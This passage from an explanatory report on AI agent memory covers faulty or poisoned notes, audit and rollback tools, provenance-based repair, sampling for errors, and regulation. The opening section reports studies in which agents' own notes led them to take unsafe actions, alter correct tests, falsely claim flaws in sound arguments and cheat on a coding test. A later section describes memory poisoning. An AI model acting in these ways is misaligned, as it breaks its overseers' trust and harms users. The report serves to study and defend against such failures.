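Narrow wording didn't help much either. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its notes about permission, versus 69–94% for the Claude models, but its notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions in every comparison. A reviewer looking for reckless instructions in an agent's notes would miss many of the notes that lead to unsafe actions.

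Fable 5, the strongest Claude model tested, was barely affected in the permission experiment, and it altered correct tests in only about 5% of runs with notes. But its notes about strictness led it to claim flaws in 54% of the sound arguments. Greater capability didn't reliably protect the other models. On a separate coding test that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from the test-repair sessions raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and by 45 points, from 29% to 74%, for the newer and stronger Opus 4.8.

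The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks so that the old instruction never applied, and they automatically loaded a short memory at the start of each task. The percentages therefore measure how strongly a misplaced note can affect an agent, not how often this happens to real users. The experiments also don't measure the benefits of such notes. Someone who has told an agent twenty times to stop asking about temporary files would reasonably want it to remember.

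Liang and colleagues suggest storing each permission with the task, the occasion and the person who gave it, and having the agent ask again before it relies on a remembered preference to do something irreversible. Because narrow notes also caused harm, they recommend testing what agents do as well as reading what they write. The housing office could test the leaflet rule by asking the agent about an income limit while the programme's website is working and checking which source the agent opens.

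## How people can check and correct an agent's choice of sources

Suppose a clerk at the housing office learns in March that the agent has been giving residents last year's income limit since January. The clerk has to find the false record, see when it arrived, remove it, and then find everything the agent has based on it. Memory products now include tools for most of these steps. Their makers explain in detail what the tools do, but say much less about how many errors people catch with them.

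### Change histories and previews

In Claude Managed Agents, every change to a record creates a new version and keeps the old one, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. The clerk could list the versions of the note about income limits and find the day the figure changed from 90,000 dollars to 80,000. The log also identifies the agent and session behind each change, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. The history includes deleted records, so it could also show that the agent had deleted its pointer to the programme page.

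The main limit is time, because Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days. It keeps recent versions of a record still in use for longer, but a pointer that the agent deleted in January could be unrecoverable by March unless the office had exported the history. There is also no restore command, so a developer has to fetch the old text and write it back. This is quick for one record but needs a script for several hundred.

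OpenClaw lets users preview some changes before they happen. Its command for promoting notes to long-term memory only lists the candidates unless the user tells it to apply the result, and its deletion command has a similar trial mode. The real run can differ from the preview if the agent writes to the memory store in between. The nightly dreaming run goes ahead whether or not anyone has looked at a preview.

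### Approval before a change takes effect

Anthropic says developers who use Claude's dreaming can let it update memory automatically or review the changes first. A dream creates a separate memory store, so an office can keep its agent on the old store until a clerk has read the new one. The clerk can also correct individual notes in the new store before the agent switches to it.

The computing cost rises roughly in line with the number and length of the transcripts the dream reads. The clerk's time may well cost more. Reading 400 notes at 30 seconds each takes over three hours, and comparing the two stores saves little time if the dream has reworded most of the notes. Approval also delays good changes. After the income limits change, residents would keep hearing the old figure until the clerk reviewed the update.

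The clerk can judge in half a minute whether a note makes sense, but "The income limit is 80,000 dollars" makes sense even though it is wrong. The clerk can only catch the error by comparing the note with the programme's page. An approval screen should therefore show each note beside the passage it came from, with a link to the original.

### Read-only stores and separate permissions

An agent can't change what is in a read-only store. Anthropic enforces the restriction in the file system, so any write fails, whatever the model has read or concluded. One session can use up to eight stores, so the housing office could put this year's limits in a read-only store and give the agent a second store for working notes.

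Stores are writable by default, so a developer has to choose to make a store read-only. In a June 2026 version of its instructions, Anthropic warned that planted text could get into a writable store and that later sessions would read it as trusted memory. It recommended read-only access for reference material and anything else the agent doesn't need to change. But somebody then has to update the store by hand. A read-only list of limits goes out of date, and the agent may still use a false figure from its working notes instead.

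OpenClaw's design reserves its instruction files for people, but what the agent can change depends on its tools. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* notes that excluding a conversation from dreaming doesn't stop the agent from editing a memory file during that conversation. To prevent this, an office also has to restrict the editing tools.

The office could also separate permission to write a note from permission to approve it, much as the editor who closes a Wikipedia dispute doesn't take part in it. Claude's dreaming suits this arrangement. Sessions that answer residents could read the approved store but not change it. A dream would read their transcripts and write proposals to a new store, which the agent couldn't use until the clerk approved it. A second model could approve notes more cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

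### Score explanations and rollback

OpenClaw can break down the score of any note it is considering for long-term memory. For the false income limit, the clerk would see that relevance and frequency contributed most to its score. That would explain why the agent kept the note and might lead the office to question the scoring, but none of the signals measures whether a note is true.

The explanation also leaves out some notes the clerk might ask about. OpenClaw excludes web text before scoring, so a clerk who wanted to know why the correct limit on the programme's page never reached long-term memory would find no score for it.

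OpenClaw's rollback commands undo only notes and diary entries that a user has imported from old files or conversations. To undo an ordinary promotion, a person has to restore text from the copy that OpenClaw saves before each rewrite. Restoring the whole file from early January would also remove two months of good notes, so correcting the one false line is usually better.

If the clerk corrects the line in a text editor, the file no longer matches the fingerprint OpenClaw stored for it. The next time the agent edits the file with its own tools, the software marks the whole file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically. This is a sensible precaution against tampering, but an honest correction could leave the agent without any of its long-term memory until somebody checks the log or runs the diagnostic command.

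### Deleting by origin

OpenClaw can also delete the memories that came from a particular conversation, participant or type of source, such as incoming Gmail messages. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), businesses needed this when an employee left or somebody asked them to erase personal data. The software removes the entries it has linked to the selected conversations and marks those conversations as forgotten. Later dreaming runs skip those conversations, so they don't recreate a deleted error from the old transcripts.

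The command selects whole conversations, so choosing a participant also selects what other people said in that person's conversations. If dreaming has merged a false limit from one conversation with correct opening hours from another, removing the limit also removes the hours. The clerk can't select by website or fact, so before removing everything the agent took from the installer's blog, somebody has to find out which conversations used it.

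OpenClaw acknowledges that the original transcripts remain, as do other agents' memories, many reworded copies, and notes made before the tracking began. A second preview with no results means only that the software found nothing more it could link to those conversations.

### Why deleting the bad record is not enough

Reworded copies matter because agents write memories from other memories. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. It also reports that one version of mem0, a popular memory system, copied the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

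In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could still reveal information after its source was deleted. They gave an agent a message containing an invented secret, had the software build a summary that repeated the secret, and then deleted the message. When asked one direct question, the agent still revealed the secret about two-thirds of the time, while matched agents that had not received it never did. After the software removed or rebuilt every summary linked to the deleted message, the agent never revealed the secret.

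In another version, the secret was split across separate records, and the agent had a method for combining the parts. Three small models reconstructed the secret in 62–99% of cases. Similarly, searching the housing agent's store for "80,000" would miss a note saying that the limit is $5,000 lower than the next town's.

Provenance links offer a better way to search. Each time the agent writes something, the software stores a link to the records it used. Suppose the false note led to a second note, "limit confirmed in two places," which led to a rule, which the agent then used in 30 answers. Starting from the false note, a reviewer can follow the links to all 32 later items. The office can also use the 30 answers to identify which residents to contact. But if the software failed to save the first link, the search would miss all 32 items.

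Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested this on records of agents' work. After a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a software change, six existing memory systems kept 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available. The researchers' own system first withdraws everything it can reach through the links, then rebuilds what it can. With complete links it left none of the affected items available, which follows directly from the design. The more informative test removed some links at random:

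| Links missing | Affected items still available |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

These figures are close to what we would expect if a typical item could be reached only by following about 19 links in a row. When 1% of links are lost, the chance that at least one of those 19 is missing is 17.4%. Nearly complete provenance records can therefore leave a lot of bad material in use.

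In the tool-use test, the system restored 45.1% of the items it considered repairable when a source was corrected, compared with 22.4% when a source was deleted. This is another reason for the clerk to correct the false limit rather than delete it, since the agent then has something to rebuild its rule from.

Some items that came from a bad record are still right. For example, if the agent also confirmed an answer by phone, the answer should stay. The repair method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an item if it has at least one other source that nobody has found faulty. This check is lenient, because that source might support only part of the item.

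The method then redoes only the steps needed for the current answer. In 150 test cases it corrected 85.3% of the answers, compared with 77.3% for the next-best method, in which a language model decided what to repair. But the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired store again, compared with 12.1% for the other method. For the housing office, the higher rate of repeat failures outweighs the extra corrections, because the next resident will probably ask the same question.

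Repairing an agent's memory cannot undo actions the agent has already taken. For example, a resident who was wrongly refused in January still needs a new letter. *MemTX* (2026), a design that also withdraws derived records, reverses actions where it can and logs the others as irreversible.

Few systems keep provenance links that a repair tool could use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 153 of 435 works addressed provenance, but mostly as fixed logs. Such logs can help an investigator, but the software can't follow them to carry out a deletion. The survey found the least work on keeping provenance intact when an agent condenses its notes, which is when the links are most likely to disappear.

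### Whether an agent can find its own faults

Every repair so far begins with a record that somebody knows is bad. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could trace its own wrong answers to their cause. Their agent remembered conversations that included pictures. Its errors could begin when it wrote, updated or retrieved a record, or when it used one in an answer.

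The researchers first measured the damage from a false record. They picked questions that the agent had answered correctly, changed the relevant fact in its records to a plausible wrong value and asked again. As a control, they reordered the sentences in those records without changing any facts.

| | Wrong answers after the change | Wrong answers in the control | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other evidence of the right answer | 71% | 3% | 68 points |
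| Other evidence still available | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

Keeping a second record or the original picture prevented most of the harm. The false records were hard to spot from the answers because the agent cited a false record in 97% of its wrong answers, so those answers looked well supported.

The model then tried to diagnose 247 failures caused by planted errors. It worked backward, checking first whether the records it had used supported the answer, then whether it had missed a better record, whether an update had removed something, and finally whether the original note was wrong. It identified the stage where the fault began in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%.

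The 67% is less impressive than it sounds because a diagnosis counted as correct if the model named the right stage in any of up to five rounds. After the first round, the researchers told the model whenever its answer was still wrong. Since there are only four stages, a model could have done well just by trying each one in turn.

Without that feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the cases with a false value. In a separate test on 1,711 ordinary questions, also without feedback, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and changed 44 of 1,244 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose modestly, from 72.7% to 75.6%, and the process required several extra model calls per question.

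People can help by reporting outcomes that the agent doesn't know about. For example, a clerk who hears that an applicant got a grant after the agent said no can tell the agent, which can then search for the cause of the discrepancy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing records won't reveal a wrong value if every record contains it.

### How many records to check

Most residents who get a wrong answer never report it, so the office also has to look for errors that nobody has complained about. It could check a random sample of records against primary documents. If 2% of the records are bad, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one is $1 - 0.98^n$. For a 95% chance, the office needs

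$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

or 149 records. At two minutes each, that takes about five hours. Rarer errors take much longer to find:

| Share of records that are bad | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

The calculation assumes that the store is much larger than the sample and that the clerk recognizes every bad record. If the clerk misses two in five bad records, a sample of 149 has only an 83% chance of revealing one, and the office would need to sample 249 records instead. Sampling the store also can't reveal records the agent wrongly deleted.

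A clerk with five hours may do better to check the records behind recent answers than to sample all records equally. Suppose a store of 1,000 records contains one false income limit, which the agent uses in a fifth of its answers. A random sample of 149 records has about a 15% chance of including it. If the clerk picks 14 recent answers at random and checks the records behind each one, the chance is over 95%. This works only if each answer is linked to the records it used. The office should still check some records that rarely come up, since a correction the agent ignores will never be among the records behind an answer.

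### Tired reviewers, and why rules should come first

If the agent writes 50 notes a day and 2% are bad, a clerk who has to approve each one will see an average of one bad note a day. After a few weeks, the clerk will be tempted to approve everything unread. That could be worse than no review, because colleagues would see the approval and assume somebody had checked the note.

The office could measure the problem by occasionally adding a note it knows is false to the queue, checking whether the clerk rejects it, and then removing it. It could also reduce the clerk's workload by approving routine notes automatically and sending the clerk only those that affect eligibility, contradict an older record or come from a new source.

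Rules deserve attention before individual notes, because a single rule can affect thousands of notes and rules change rarely enough for someone to examine each change properly. These rules include the score a note needs for promotion, the list of excluded sources, the instructions for dreaming and the choice of which stores the agent can change. Lowering the score needed for promotion, for example, affects every note that scores between the old value and the new one.

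The clerk could test a proposed rule by running the same 50 questions before and after the change and comparing the answers and sources. Reading the rule isn't enough, just as the wording of an agent's notes was a poor guide to the harm they caused. People also still need to check individual notes, because even a good rule can let in a misread table. A new rule may also leave old notes unchanged. For instance, OpenClaw's source exclusions apply only to later imports.

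### Reliability labels from NewsGuard

A small office could also rely on outside ratings of its sources. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show reliability ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, which the company describes as apolitical, and report on each site's ownership, financing and record.

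In NewsGuard's election audit, the chatbots almost never identified partisan sites as partisan. Novaknown reports that in 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself. A label with the owner's name would have given readers of those answers information the chatbot left out.

Chatbots sometimes provide this context themselves. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment by NPR and NewsGuard in which ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Knowing where a particular number came from can be more useful than a score for a whole website, but users can't count on chatbots to explain this.

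NewsGuard sells the extension for $4.95 a month, so it profits when people worry about chatbots' sources. In June, NewsGuard launched its own chatbot, which draws only on 12,000 publishers that the company has vetted, so NewsGuard competes with the products it audits. NewsGuard's terms forbid research use of the extension, which makes independent testing harder.

Conservative critics, including the Media Research Center, accuse NewsGuard of rating right-leaning outlets too harshly. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same criteria to every site. As with Wikipedia's list, a gap between average scores doesn't show who is right. But critics can at least challenge specific points in the published criteria and written report.

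In a randomized trial published in 2022, Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested whether labels change what people read. They had people install an earlier version of the extension, which labelled search results and social media posts. The labels didn't measurably improve the quality of the news the average participant read, although there were signs of improvement among those who had read the largest amount of unreliable news. People may respond differently to labels inside a chatbot's answer.

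The labels would do little for the housing office. They appear after the chatbot has chosen its sources, so they don't change the choice. They also rate only news sites, so they don't cover the installer's blog or the programme's page. And a newspaper with an excellent score could still have an article online that gives last year's income limit.

### What OWASP and the EU AI Act ask for

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included memory and context poisoning in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious content that an agent will store and later trust. Researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes do this by using an agent in the ordinary way, without direct access to its memory.

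OWASP's voluntary guidance recommends many of the tools described above. It advises developers to check content before storing it, keep different users' memories apart, record where entries came from and save snapshots so that they can restore earlier versions. It also advises against automatically feeding an agent's output back into trusted memory, which would help against accidental errors as well as attacks.

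OpenClaw argues that scanning content can't reliably catch a planted fact, so it restricts what can enter long-term memory based on its origin. This is reasonable, since a false income limit, for example, looks just like a true one. But OpenClaw acknowledges that these restrictions won't stop every poisoning attack.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements on this subject cover only high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Other articles require providers and the organizations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anthropic's guaranteed history and OpenClaw's audit log both cover only 30 days, so an office that wanted to rely on either for six months of records would have to export it. OpenClaw's audit log also omits message content and file names, so it could show that the agent had acted but not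 which figure it had stored.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A clerk who approves 50 notes a day without reading them would hardly meet the article's purpose, even with controls to override and stop the system.

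Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. It is unclear from the text whether this covers an agent whose memory changes while its underlying model stays the same.

The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. An equivalent housing agent in the EU might be included if it decided applications. Its status would be less clear if it only answered questions about a heat-pump grant, because the grant may not count as an essential benefit and answering a question isn't the same as deciding an application.

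These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, to listed uses such as assessing benefits, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
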